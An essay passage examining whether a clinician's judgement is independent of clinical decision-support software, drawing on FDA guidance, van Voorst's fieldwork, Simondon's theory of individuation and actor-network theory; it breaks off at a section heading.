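# Whether a clinician's judgement is independent of the algorithms and tools around it

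## What does it mean to call a clinician's judgement independent?

Hospitals use software to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, get worse or respond to a treatment. The rules for such software mostly assume that the program advises and the clinician then makes up her own mind. Philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists have disputed that she does, arguing that people and their tools shape each other so thoroughly that no separate person remains to decide. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which of at least four meanings of "independent" is intended.

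In a hypothetical case, a radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's chest. Software has already circled a small nodule in the left lung and displayed a risk score of 3 out of 100. Her hospital requires no follow-up for scores under 5. She looks at the nodule, agrees that it is harmless and signs a report saying so. The nodule turns out to be cancer. When the hospital reviews the case, somebody asks whether she exercised independent judgement.

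### Four senses of independence

The reviewer might ask whether the radiologist would have called the nodule harmless if the software had given no score. If so, her judgement was causally independent of the score, even though she saw it and agreed with it. Nobody can repeat that reading without the score, so the answer for a single case is a conjecture. Experimenters approach the question by giving comparable clinicians the same cases with and without the software. But "without" could mean without the score on this scan or without the years she has spent reading scans beside the program. If she has learned to read scans as the program does, she may give the same verdict on a day when it is down. Her judgement is then causally independent of that day's score, but quite possibly not of the tool.

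Statistical independence is a property of many readings and never of one. It holds when, given the patient's true condition, the clinician's errors do not vary with the algorithm's errors. The condition about the patient matters because two competent readers will agree often simply through both being right. What counts is whether they go wrong together. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a cancerous nodule, that the software misses 100 of them, and that the radiologist also misses 100. If their errors are independent, she misses one in ten wherever one looks: 10 of the 100 that the software missed and 90 of the 900 that it caught. In symbols, for patients with cancer,

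P(she errs | the software errs) = P(she errs) = 0.1.

She therefore catches 90 of the software's 100 errors. Now suppose that she errs on 60 of those 100 patients and only 40 of the other 900. Her overall accuracy is unchanged, but P(she errs | the software errs) has risen to 0.6, so she catches only 40 of the software's errors, fewer than half as many as before.

A clinician's judgement can be causally independent of a tool even when her errors are not statistically independent of the tool's errors, and the reverse is also possible. A radiologist in another building who never sees the software's score may miss the same faint nodules as the software because faint nodules are hard for everybody to see. Now imagine a program that makes her measure every nodule before it shows her anything. The program changes her judgements, because she catches cancers she would have missed alone, but its mistakes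 about a particular nodule may have no bearing on hers. Influence can also be selective. In the case study reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, the AI influenced doctors' judgements, but they followed its opinions mostly when those opinions were correct and relatively seldom when they were wrong.

A radiologist's judgement is evidentially independent if she can examine the grounds of the software's recommendation for herself. A bare "3" gives her nothing to examine. She can study the scan and form her own view of the nodule, but that is a second opinion and doesn't tell her why the software gave a low score. If the program also showed the diameter it had measured, the shape it had assigned to the edges and the growth since the last scan, she could check each of these against the images. She might have all of this on the screen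 but glance at the 3 and move on, in which case her judgement is evidentially independent but causally dependent. Or she might get only the number, ignore it and reach the verdict she would have reached anyway, in which case her judgement is causally independent but evidentially dependent.

The last sense is independence of agency, which means that the clinician makes the decision, rather than a larger unit that includes the tool. Facts about influence do not settle who made the decision. A judge whom a barrister persuades still gives the judgment herself. Equally, two people who carry a table together have carried it jointly even if either could have carried it alone, so someone who believes in the larger unit can still hold that it made the decision even if the radiologist would have said "harmless" without the score. Inferring "she was not the one who decided" from "the tool changed what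 she decided" requires a further premise about what makes something an agent, and much of the dispute is about that premise.

### Decision support, oversight and three kinds of system

The software in the scan case is clinical decision support, which means software that gives a clinician a score, alert, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. In the United States part of the legal definition turns on evidential independence. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a 2016 statute took certain decision support software out of the legal category of medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria for the exemption. One of them is that the software should enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the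 recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Software that meets all the criteria is "non-device" decision support, and the FDA regulates the rest as it does other devices, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. (Software that analyses medical images, like the radiologist's, fails on a separate criterion and stays a device.)

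That criterion combines two senses of independence. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is evidential, while not relying primarily on the recommendation is closer to causal, and the wording links them as though the first would secure the second. The criterion also concerns the software's purpose, so a product can meet it even if nobody on the ward ever opens the panel that displays the reasons. The FDA takes some account of conditions of use. The National Law Review reports that, under the revised guidance, the agency will consider how time-critical the clinician's decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. That seems right, since reasons that take ten minutes to check are of little use to a clinician who has one minute to decide.

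Human oversight requires a person to monitor an AI system and be able to correct or reject its output. The radiologist had that ability, and she also has it throughout the run of 1,000 patients, even in the version where she lets 60 of the software's 100 misses through. Her authority to overrule the software protects patients only if she is likely to use it when the software is wrong.

How much these questions matter depends on the clinician's role. Some systems decide without review. A program that screens photographs of the retina, for example, can refer a patient to a specialist or send him home without a clinician looking at the picture. No clinician has then made a judgement about that patient that could be independent, so oversight has to mean something like auditing the program's results afterwards. Other systems, such as the one in the scan case, assist by giving an output to a clinician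 who is to reach her own conclusion. The order matters here, because if a radiologist records her verdict before the score appears, the score for that scan cannot have influenced it.

Systems that generate text are harder to classify. They draft consultation notes, summarise patients' records or compose replies to patients' messages, and the clinician edits and signs the result. Often there is no single verdict for her to compare with her own, but a draft can affect what she concludes without recommending anything. A summary may be true in every sentence and still omit the one blood result that would have worried her. She could find the omission only by reading the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The categories also overlap in use. If nobody on a ward has time to check the basis for an assisting system's score, the system in effect decides without review.

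### Van Voorst's case against the overseer

In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2024), a commentary for medical readers, the University of Amsterdam anthropologist Roanne van Voorst briefly sets out the view that clinicians do not decide separately from their tools. The commentary comes out of Health-AI, a five-year project with fieldwork in hospitals in the Netherlands, China, Norway, Estonia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. It is based directly on roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who use algorithms in their daily work and 35 ethicists and software engineers. One professor in the discussions asked whether a weatherman understands the algorithm behind his forecast, whether anyone will hold him responsible when it fails, and why doctors should be treated differently.

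According to van Voorst, participants repeatedly complained that carers are expected to fully understand the software in order to oversee it. She does not say how she chose the participants or how many of the 156 held each view. The roundtables are good evidence that people who work with these systems have this complaint, but they cannot show how widespread it is.

She gives four reasons why it is naive to think that the algorithm supplies a calculation or advice and the physician then follows it or departs from it. The reason most relevant to independence is that this picture assumes what she calls "individuation", the belief that people reach their decisions "independently of other elements in the world around them", which she considers simply incorrect. People tend to overtrust computers, even systems that are little more than a digital protocol, because algorithms seem objective. But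 physicians who have met too many false positives begin to ignore the alarms on purpose. Either way, she points out, the computer has influenced what the physician does. She concedes that researchers still know little about which kind of influence occurs, when, and in whom.

That evidence is causal, showing (if the studies she cites are sound) that clinicians would often have acted differently without the tool. Her conclusion, that the autonomous human decision-maker is an outdated concept, is about agency, and the commentary gives no premise connecting the two. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025), a longer article based on her hospital fieldwork, makes the same inference. It attributes decisions to a hybrid of human and machine and adds that the two, working separately, would likely have decided differently. That may be true, but a doctor who telephones a colleague might also have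 decided differently without the call, and few people conclude that the call created a new decision-maker.

The remaining reasons are more practical. Most clinicians cannot easily understand or verify how an AI system reaches its results, so they lack evidential independence. Van Voorst does not expect explainable AI to solve this problem. She relies on an article by Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors, who argue that present techniques can describe in general how a system works but cannot reliably explain an individual output, and who favour rigorous validation of the models instead. She also has little hope that short courses will help people who have trained for years in medicine and not in computation. A professor of cardiology told her that colleagues attend the training as a formality while already thinking about the next patient. Requiring clinicians to check the output also risks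 shifting responsibility to them from the designers and buyers of the software.

Managers also expect AI to speed up the work, and the faster pace leaves no time to examine its output. In a court study she cites, judges were supposed to read the case file, reach a conclusion and then compare it with the computer's suggestion. Under pressure, they often followed the suggestion without reviewing the file separately. The software also brings clinicians new chores, such as extra forms to fill in and false alarms to check.

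Her last reason is about skill. Experienced doctors and nurses rely on a trained gut feeling, and some told her that they can smell when something is wrong with a patient. As digital training takes up more of the curriculum, younger clinicians will have less chance to develop this. Van Voorst writes that an older physician may be able to weigh her intuitive diagnosis against the AI's result, while a younger one may struggle to. "Without the tool" is ambiguous here too, because someone who has never diagnosed without the software may have no earlier judgement to fall back on.

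These practical reasons are hard to reconcile with the claim about individuation. If the older physician can compare her own diagnosis with the machine's, then at least one clinician judges separately in the sense that oversight requires. Lack of knowledge, time and practice make a separate overseer work badly, and a hospital could in principle address each of them. But if no human ever decides separately from a computer, more time and better training will not produce a separate overseer. Van Voorst does not choose between these positions. When she lists her four issues again in the conclusion, she leaves out individuation, counts the demand for explainable AI and the lack of computational skill as two issues, and describes the human overseer as "crucial". The practical case is stronger and does not need the philosophical one.

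Van Voorst's use of "individuation" is confusing because the word is also the central term of the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who means nearly the opposite by it. For Simondon it names a process, "the genesis of the individual and its associated milieu", as Barthélémy (2012) puts it in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*. An individual comes into being together with its surroundings, whereas van Voorst uses the word for the belief that people decide apart from their surroundings. Both writers reject the ready-made, self-contained individual, but her term for this mistaken view is Simondon's term for his alternative to it. In the 2025 article, where she does cite Simondon, she calls the view she opposes "individuality", which fits his usage better. A plainer name for the assumption is the separate decision-maker, meaning a person assumed to decide independently of the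 things around her, and using it would keep "individuation" for Simondon's process.

The commentary does not cite Simondon. It cites Govia (2020), *Coproduction, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, for the sentence that defines individuation, but neither that word nor Simondon's name appears there. Leah Govia, an anthropologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, uses the concept of coproduction, which she takes from the science scholar Sheila Jasanoff. It means that technology does not develop in isolation and that people make it together with "social practices, identities, norms, conventions, discourses, instruments and institutions". Her key respondents were seven AI specialists, including professors of computer science, doctoral students and the head of a start-up. None was interviewed as a clinician, and she says the sample is small and local.

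Govia also argues mostly in the other direction, against separating technology from society. One professor told her that AI had always been about building "machines that are operating independently from humans", and she replies with examples of how much human interpretation such machines contain. One is Interact, a program that predicts emotional reactions from dictionaries of cultural meaning with labels such as "Japan 1989-2002", which treat a culture as one fixed thing. This implies that the radiologist's software contains other people's choices, but not that the radiologist would have read the scan differently without the score, let alone that someone or something else made the decision. Coproduction is supposed to work both ways, so van Voorst can reasonably cite Govia for general support, but Govia offers no evidence about clinical decisions. The case against the autonomous decision-maker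 therefore has to depend on the other works that van Voorst cites, chiefly a 1995 essay by the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, and on whatever support Simondon himself provides.

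## What is individuation, and how did it become an argument about decisions?

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) wanted to know how individuals, whether crystals, animals or people, come to exist. He submitted his main thesis on this question in 1958, along with a second thesis about machines. The book on machines appeared the same year, but the main thesis came out piecemeal. *About time* (Hewlett, 2022), a review of the English translation, dates an abridged version of the first two parts to 1964, the third part to 1989, the complete French text to 2005 and the English one to 2020. In the meantime, English-speaking readers knew him largely through other thinkers, and *On Gilbert Simondon* (2009), an issue of the journal *Parrhesia*, had to point out that he was not Deleuze, Heidegger or Marx.

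Simondon's theory is not about decisions. Callon and Law, the sociologists on whom van Voorst relies, developed their view of decisions in the 1990s from studies of laboratories and engineering projects. Like Simondon, they reject the idea that individuals exist ready-made, but they replace it with a different account.

### The brick and the crystal

Simondon thought that philosophers had given only two accounts of where individuals come from, and that both were wrong. Atomists start with tiny individuals that have always existed and build everything else out of them. This leaves the atoms unexplained and treats relations as things that happen to atoms that are already complete. The other account, Aristotle's hylomorphism (from the Greek words for matter and form), holds that an individual comes about when a form unites with some matter, as the shape of a mould unites with clay to make a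 brick. Simondon objects that the matter and the form must already exist as definite things before they unite, so the account assumes the kind of being it was supposed to explain. He also objects that it leaves out the process by which they unite.

Simondon (1964), in *Simondon and the Physico-Biological Genesis of the Individual*, a draft translation of his opening chapter, argues that making a brick takes more than a form and some matter. A worker who presses fine wet sand into a brick mould gets only a heap of sand. Clay dug from a marsh contains roots and gravel, so somebody has to dry it, crush it, sift it and knead it into an even paste. Somebody also has to build a mould that opens without damaging the brick, and dust the inside so that the clay will not stick. The clay therefore has a good deal of form before it enters the mould, and the mould that supplies the brick's form is itself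 made of matter, such as wood or iron.

When the worker presses the clay in, the pressure travels through the paste until the walls stop it. The walls push back with equal force but hardly move, so they do almost no work. Simondon concludes that the mould only sets a limit, and that the clay takes its shape through the energy the worker has put into it. A worker could even make a brick by hand, without a mould. The hylomorphic account describes only the two ends of this process and leaves out the middle. Simondon compares it to the knowledge of a man who stays outside the workshop. According to Barthélémy, Simondon thought the account lasted so long because this is how brickmaking looks to a master who gives the order and leaves the moulding to a slave.

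Similarly, in the official account of clinical decision support, a finished recommendation reaches a clinician whose judgement is already formed, and the clinician accepts or rejects it. Simondon did not discuss such a case, but his objection suggests examining how both the recommendation and the clinician were prepared. The hospital chose 5 as the threshold for follow-up, the engineers chose what the program should circle, and the radiologist spent months learning how far to trust the circles. Examining this preparation is useful, but it doesn't establish who decides.

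Hewlett thinks Simondon dismisses rival views too easily. Aristotle distinguished a thing's coming into being from later changes in it, such as Socrates' birth from his dyeing his hair, so someone who believes in matter and form can also believe that individuals change once they exist. Against the atomists, Simondon relies on the fact that "atom" and "individual" both come from words for what cannot be cut, but this does little to show that the atomists' particles and ordinary individuals are the same sort of thing. He also takes the existence of energy and matter for granted himself. These objections weaken his claim to have refuted two traditions in a few pages, but they do much less damage to his account of the brick.

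His own model of how an individual forms is a crystal growing in a solution. Lamarre (2012), in *Humans and Machines*, explains it with the example of rock candy. A cook dissolves as much sugar as she can in hot water and lets it cool. The water now contains more sugar than it could stably hold at that temperature, yet the sugar stays dissolved. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it lasts while nothing disturbs it, but a very small disturbance can tip it into another state. The cook then dips a string into the solution. Sugar settles on a speck on the string whose surface happens to match the structure of a sugar crystal, and each layer serves as the pattern for the next.

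The process leaves a crystal surrounded by a weaker solution, neither of which existed before the string went in. Simondon calls the earlier state "preindividual", meaning that it contained the potential for individuals but no individual yet. He calls the surroundings that form along with the individual its "milieu". Lamarre adds that the milieu in Simondon's full sense also runs through the crystal, since some water stays trapped in the lattice. The crystal stops growing if the cook takes it out and starts again when she puts it back.

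Simondon's readers disagree about which of these ideas is central to his theory. Deleuze (1966), in *Review of Gilbert Simondon's L'individu et sa genese physico-biologique*, calls the existence of a metastable system the preliminary condition of individuation, which earlier philosophers had failed to recognise. Hewlett ranks metastability among the less significant concepts and emphasises relation, the idea that an individual is a continuing process that exists only relative to a milieu. Relation is the idea that matters for the question of the clinician. Barthélémy warns, however, that the individual should not be explained from its milieu, because both have to be explained from the preindividual state. The claim that hospital software shapes doctors may well be true, but it is more ordinary than Simondon's because it starts with the software already there.

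### From crystals to people

For Simondon, a crystal is truly an individual only while it is crystallising. A living being keeps some metastability inside it and so goes on individuating for as long as it lives. People also individuate in a way he calls transindividual, in which a group forms with a unity and personality of its own, and its members' personalities form along with it. He contrasts this with the merely "interindividual", where complete persons deal with one another from outside. The purely psychological and the purely social are only limiting cases of the transindividual. Barthélémy describes the passage into such a group as emotional. Some emotions temporarily loosen a person's individuality, which lets her take hold of herself again through the collective. Anxiety does not, because in anxiety the "I" tries to realise itself without a "we".

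A trainee who joins a radiology department might be an example. She acquires opinions from her colleagues, but she also becomes a certain kind of doctor, and the department changes slightly as she does. The software could play a part in this too. Simondon thought that networks of modern machines made possible a transindividual that was both human and technical, and that idea is the best place to start looking for the hybrid clinician in his work.

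There are two difficulties, however. Barthélémy notes that personality changes discontinuously, through profound reorganisations that happen only from time to time. A radiologist may read many scans in a day, and it would be odd to suppose that each one reorganises her personality. The second difficulty concerns the software. Hewlett points out that Simondon never explains how stones and technical objects, which seem finished, fit into a theory in which individuals are always in process. At least until its next update, a program whose makers fixed its parameters before sale looks more like the stone than the growing crystal.

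### The laboratory director and his fax machine

The move from persons to decisions is easiest to see in actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that Callon, Law and Bruno Latour developed from studies of science and technology. Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, describes society as patterned networks of people, machines, animals, texts, money and buildings. He argues that anything that acts is itself such a network, but that we overlook this while the network holds together. The owner of a television, for example, sees one object until it breaks down, and then sees a set of components and a repairman. Law says that he himself would not be a sociologist who writes papers without his computer, colleagues, books and telephone.

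Callon and Law (1997), in *After the individual in society*, take up the theme of their 1995 essay, "Agency and the Hybrid Collectif". A hybrid collectif is an arrangement of people and things whose relations carry and modify an action. In their retelling of Latour's study, Louis Pasteur was a network of laboratories, notebooks, statistics, domesticated bacteria and sheep. At a public trial on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, he told journalists and officials that the dying sheep were the ones without the vaccine. Because the sheep behaved as he said they should, he could for the moment speak for the whole network as Pasteur the great scientist. Callon and Law conclude that a stable actor is both a point and a network, that is, both an individual and a collective.

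Callon and Law's main example for decisions is Andrew, the director of a large British laboratory. They ask the reader to imagine him without his fax machine and telephones, his secretary, his computer, the reports that cross his desk, and the trains and planes to Brussels. The members of his laboratory start to ignore him or treat him as a porter. Callon and Law suggest that he would no longer be a strategist, capable of calculating and making decisions. They then give him everything back and put him in a meeting, with figures showing how many "man years" the staff have devoted to each project. The laboratory's most important project seems to be getting too few, and Andrew wants to act before it falls behind. He can do so only because scientists have filled in time sheets and administrators have checked and coded them. Callon and Law conclude that strategic action is a property of the collective.

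Removing the fax machine shows that Andrew needs his equipment and staff to be a strategist. It doesn't show that they decide with him, since he also needs oxygen, which takes no part in his decisions. Callon and Law anticipate the objection that Andrew does the acting and the rest is a support system. They call this misleading because the capacity for strategy comes from the whole arrangement, not from one element of it. But a pianist can't perform without a piano, and one could reasonably say that the capacity to perform belongs to both. If she plays the slow movement too fast, it doesn't follow that the piano helped choose the tempo. Similarly, Andrew's equipment and staff could share in his capacity for strategy without sharing in his decisions.

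The time sheets support Callon and Law's argument better than the fax machine does. Whoever designed the categories on them has affected what Andrew will notice and worry about, and different categories might have hidden the problem. A clinical risk score does this more directly, since it concerns the patient the doctor has to decide about. So Callon and Law are right that some equipment does more than allow a decision-maker to keep working. But they need a way to tell when contributing to someone's decision amounts to sharing in making it, and they don't supply one.

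They are also not quite consistent about how much they deny. They call it "dangerously misleading" to say that Andrew is a strategist, but elsewhere in the article they grant that it is sometimes useful to talk of individuals as discrete objects, and equally appropriate to treat them as collective effects. They also allow that an arrangement like Andrew's creates its own "locus of control" and draws some boundary between inside and outside. If so, the network has produced a place where somebody decides, and Andrew is there to do it, even though he depends on the network.

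Not every collective has such a place. Callon and Law contrast Andrew's laboratory with the large experiments in high-energy physics that Karin Knorr-Cetina studied. In those experiments, they report, nobody can distinguish the scientists' contributions from those of the particle detectors, and the team may send someone who took no part in the experiment to present its results. This contrast matters more for medicine than the general thesis that everything that acts is a network. That thesis holds equally for Andrew and for the physicists, so we cannot use it to decide which of them a hospital ward resembles. Law similarly thinks we must settle case by case whether machines shape social relations, and whether we can separate people and machines at all.

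### Who or what counts as an actor?

Later writers use the name "distributed agency" for the view that the capacity to act belongs to arrangements of people and things, not to people alone. An obvious objection is that this view counts too many things as taking part in an action. The radiologist could not read the scan without a chair, a light switch and electricity, but few people would say that the light switch had a share in the diagnosis.

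N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who writes on computing, offers a criterion that excludes the switch. In *Unthought* (2017) she replaces the division between humans and nonhumans with one between cognizers and noncognizers. She defines cognition as a process of interpreting information in contexts that give it meaning. People, animals, plants and many computer systems do this, while a glacier or a tornado may have enormous effects without interpreting anything. A cognitive assemblage is an arrangement in which people and technical systems pass information and interpretations to one another. The radiologist and her software would belong to one, but the chair would not be a cognizer in it.

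Hayles's distinction is an improvement on treating everything alike, but if a plant is a cognizer, then being a cognizer is not enough to be able to make a medical decision or answer for one. We can use the distinction to identify which parts of the arrangement process information about the patient. We would still have to ask what else, if anything, a decision-maker must be able to do.

In *Dimensions of autonomy in human–algorithm relations*, Laura Savolainen and Minna Ruckenstein describe people and algorithms adjusting to each other over time, which is closer to Simondon's picture than a single act of advice is. How far this applies in a hospital depends on the program. Software that learns from a user's behaviour can adjust to her while she adjusts to it. If the program's parameters are fixed, only the radiologist adjusts from day to day, and the program can adjust to her only through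 changes the manufacturer makes.

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley made a deeper objection in "Epistemological Chicken" (1992). Their main target was Callon's study of Saint-Brieuc Bay, which described fishermen, marine biologists and scallops in the same vocabulary, as parties to a negotiation. Collins and Yearley argued that sociologists know something about people but have to rely on biologists for what they know about scallops. An account that treats both alike therefore gives authority back to the scientists the sociologist was supposed to be studying. It also hides the differences between what people do and what things do, which a sociologist is well placed to describe. In the case of the scan, "the software flagged the nodule and the radiologist cleared it" makes the two sound like colleagues who disagree, although only the radiologist can explain herself to the patient's family or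 change her mind because a colleague has given her a reason.

Callon and Latour replied in the same volume, in "Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!" They wanted to treat the division between nature and society as a result and study how people come to draw it, because an analyst who begins with humans on one side and things on the other has assumed what she should explain. They did not want to take scientists' word about nature or to explain nature by society.

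Law also defended symmetry as "an analytical stance, not an ethical position". Saying that people and objects are not fundamentally different does not commit him to treating people as machines or denying them rights and duties. In their 1997 article, Callon and Law also say that no universal rule determines where humanity begins and ends in difficult cases, such as embryos and patients on life support.

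This seems a reasonable way to do research. An observer in a reading room who asks what the software does, as well as what the doctors do, may notice things she would miss by watching only the doctors. But if she has chosen to describe people and programs in the same terms, her description lacks a separate human decision-maker because of that choice, so she can't present the absence as a discovery about hospitals. The hard cases don't help much either, since uncertainty about an embryo is no reason to be uncertain whether a radiologist, or her software, is a person.

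### The argument in steps

The case against the separate decision-maker, then, combines a claim about persons with a claim about action. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person comes to be who she is together with her surroundings, including her tools. (*How persons come to be*)
2. A clinician's abilities to perceive, judge and decide are among the things that form in this way. (*How persons come to be*)
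3. She keeps those abilities, and can use them, only within an arrangement of people and things. (*How persons come to be, and stay, what they are*)
4. When she decides about this patient, the algorithm's output is part of that arrangement and affects what she decides. (*Single decisions*)
5. Whatever is part of the arrangement and affects the decision has a share in making it. (*Single decisions*)
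6. Therefore the clinician does not decide alone.

Simondon is the source for (1), though he adds that a person's surroundings come into being with her. Law and the story of Andrew are the sources for (3). The evidence van Voorst cites about overtrust and ignored alarms supports (4), at least for many clinicians on many occasions.

The argument is valid, but (6) follows from (4) and (5) alone. Even if a radiologist had developed in complete isolation, she would not have decided alone if the score affected her verdict today and everything that affects a verdict shares in making it. The claims about how persons come to be therefore add nothing to the argument unless they give us a reason to believe one of the claims about single decisions.

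They give us little reason to believe that the algorithm affected this decision. Software that has trained her eye for years need not have influenced today's reading, and a score can sway a doctor the first time she uses the program, before it has had time to form her. We have to investigate decisions to find out what happened on a given day.

If the claims about persons are meant to support (5) instead, they fail because forming the person who decides is not the same as deciding. Suppose the radiologist learned to read scans from a professor who died ten years ago. He shaped her habits of looking more than any program has, and she would not be the same doctor without him. But he has no share in today's decision, except in the loose sense in which her parents have one too. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy accept that other people and institutions form us, and they still think we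 can govern ourselves.

A follower of Simondon might answer that this separates individuation from decision, which he joined. On his view, a living being is always individuating, and deciding is part of how it does so, so there is no finished person who then makes decisions. This reply has some force against anyone who thinks the self is complete before it encounters a computer, but (5) doesn't follow from it. In the crystal example, growth requires the solution at every moment, yet the crystal and the solution remain two things. Hewlett stresses that, for Simondon, individuals depend on their milieu but are also to some extent unified and distinct from it. A clinician who is always individuating, in constant exchange with her tools, can therefore still be the one who decides.

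That leaves (5) to stand by itself, and its meaning depends on the phrase "a share in making it". If that means only that the algorithm contributed something, then (5) is close to a truism, and (6) is true of nearly every decision, with or without a computer. A doctor who consults a textbook does not decide alone in this sense. If this were a reason to give up on human oversight of algorithms, it would be an equally good reason to give up on a consultant's oversight of junior doctors, whose reports also affect what she thinks.

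A share could instead mean that the algorithm is part of the agent that decides, so that clinician and software form one hybrid decision-maker. Van Voorst needs this reading to conclude that the autonomous human decision-maker is an outdated concept. But it makes (5) a large claim, and the light switch would again have to count as part of the agent, since it too belongs to the arrangement and affects what the radiologist can see. Hayles's distinction would exclude the switch but not the laboratory machine that measures the patient's blood sugar, which doesn't seem to become part of the agent by supplying information. This reading, like van Voorst's own inference, lacks a rule for when separate things make up a single agent. Neither Simondon's theory nor actor-network theory contains a suitable one, though the philosophers who proposed the extended mind have tried to provide one.

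### Simondon against the hybrid

Some of Simondon's interpreters would reject the hybrid reading of him for a different reason. Lamarre contrasts him with the literature on cyborgs, which celebrates the blurring of human and machine. Lamarre argues that speaking of a blend assumes two identities that existed first and were then mixed. Simondon attacked this assumption in the account of a brick as finished form meeting finished matter. By the same reasoning, a "hybrid of human and machine" made by adding an algorithm to a clinician begins with two ready-made individuals, so van Voorst's phrase for the combined decision-maker is less Simondonian in this respect than it looks.

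In Lamarre's reading, Simondon keeps humans and machines distinct, but not as two substances with nothing in common. One can compare how each comes about without concluding that they are the same. Simondon admired Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but thought it dangerous because it tended to erase the difference between the two. Barthélémy gives the same warning. Simondon compares the development of machines with that of living beings, but a living being is a working whole from the beginning, while a machine only approaches that condition as engineers improve it. He regarded the perfect automaton as a myth, because a machine with no indeterminacy left in its operation could not take in outside information and so could not do what people imagine it doing.

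Barthélémy also attributes to Simondon the hope of coupling human beings and technology in a new kind of collective, so a defender of hybrids has some basis for citing him. But Simondon had a definite idea of what people should do in such a coupling. He thought that industrial workers had become assistants to machines that now carried the tools in their place. He wanted to let the machines do that work while people repaired and oversaw them.

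Simondon, whose vocabulary is now used in arguments against the human overseer, wanted people to be overseers. In a sentence that Lamarre quotes, he says a person "has a role to play between machines rather than over and above them". He considered standing above machines and giving them orders another version of the relation between master and slave. To work between machines, a person has to understand how they function, and Simondon wanted this understanding to become part of general culture. The clinicians in van Voorst's discussions complained that they were expected to have it and did not. Simondon would have seen that as a failure of education and of the way people organise work, not as evidence that doctor and machine had become one.

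## What do observers see when clinicians work with algorithms?

The case for a hybrid decision-maker depends partly on what happens when a clinician decides about a particular patient. Researchers have not often observed this directly. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, surveyed work on decision support and found comparatively few studies of algorithms in actual use. Much of the existing fieldwork comes from anthropologists and organisation researchers who sit beside clinicians and write down what they do and say. They have seen clinicians dispute a program's output and ignore it, and in one laboratory treat it as beyond doubt. It is harder to establish whether they have also seen hybrids making decisions.

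### Records, protocols and webcams

Tools shaped clinicians' decisions long before hospitals had machine learning. In a 1990s article, the Dutch sociologist of medicine Marc Berg argued that patient records help shape doctors' conclusions as well as store them. A form with headings for complaint, history and examination, for instance, can affect which questions a doctor asks and in what order. In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), Berg found that staff could make decision-support programs and treatment protocols work only by adapting them to the patient and the ward, and that these tools also changed the staff's routines.

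Berg's work is good evidence that staff and protocols influence each other, but it also makes a protocol's influence on staff look as ordinary as a textbook's. Staff who adjust a protocol to suit a patient must have some view of that patient that did not come from the protocol.

Anthropologists call this sort of adaptation "tinkering". Annemarie Mol and Jeannette Pols use the word to mean attentive experimenting to find out what works for this patient at this moment. Pols studied Dutch nurses who looked after chronically ill people through telecare. According to van Voorst's account of the study, Pols found that the nurses were in touch with their patients more often than before, though many had feared that telecare would lead to neglect. A nurse who visits a patient at home may see dishes that have stood in the sink for six days, or smell that he has not washed. A webcam gives her much less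 information. The nurses made up for this by going through a lot of data, considering whether it seemed reliable, and contacting the patient sooner when something bothered them.

Pols called this a "mechanical sixth sense" but did not fully define it. Van Voorst suggests that it is extra attention, which comes from the fear that technology will make a nurse overlook something. Much of it seems to be a lower threshold for phoning. The nurses could judge sensibly when to phone because they had made home visits and knew what a webcam leaves out.

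### The dermatologist and the mole classifier

Van Voorst extends these ideas to AI in the 2025 article that describes clinician and algorithm as a hybrid. She draws on fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, part of research she began in 2021. She interviewed medical staff, talked with them informally and spent time in their offices, canteens and staff rooms. She found more interviewees by asking the first ones to recommend other influential people in the field. This is a practical way to gain access to hospitals, which are wary of outsiders, but enthusiasts may well recommend other enthusiasts. She does not say how many people she interviewed or how many decisions she watched.

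In one Dutch hospital a dermatologist showed van Voorst a program that estimates from a photograph how likely a mole is to be cancerous. Its engineers had told her that it gave clear guidance in round numbers and colours, so she asked him at what percentage he would remove a mole. He replied that it did not work like that, and that when the number was extremely high he started to investigate whether the alarm was valid or the system had "gone haywire". The dermatologists knew that in pilot studies the program had rarely missed a cancer but had often raised false alarms. When the program showed a high score in alarming red, he narrowed his eyes, zoomed in on the photograph and said he wanted to see the patient before doing anything. He could not say exactly why. "You just know," said another doctor, who had graduated about three years earlier.

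Van Voorst recognises Pols's mechanical sixth sense here, but she goes further and calls the work of the dermatologist and the program "collaborative tinkering". In her account, each keeps adjusting to the other until they reach a joint decision. She also notes that one doctor called the software her "thinking buddy", and that doctors would say "well, I don't believe you" to the screen when they suspected a false alarm.

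The scene is easier to read as one person checking an instrument. The program only produced a number, while the dermatologist looked at the photograph again and proposed to look at the mole itself. Knowing about the false alarms gave him a reason to be sceptical, even if he could not say what was wrong with this result. His remarks to the screen don't show that he thought the program had a share in his decision, since people also swear at printers and hardly any of them think that of the printer.

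He also scrutinized high scores more than low ones. By his own account, the real work begins when the score is very high. He glances at the photographs of moles with low scores, as he did with a harmless one while van Voorst sat next to him, but he doesn't investigate them further. This is a reasonable way to spend his time because the program seldom misses a cancer. However, it means his independence protects patients mostly from needless worry and surgery, and much less from a missed cancer.

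Van Voorst writes that it is very hard to tell who made such a decision and why, and her best answer is that the hybrid made it. But the score was already on the screen beside the photograph, so an observer had no earlier judgement by the clinician to compare with it. The difficulty may come from the order in which he received the information. If so, it is not evidence of a joint decision-maker.

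### The Estonian laboratory

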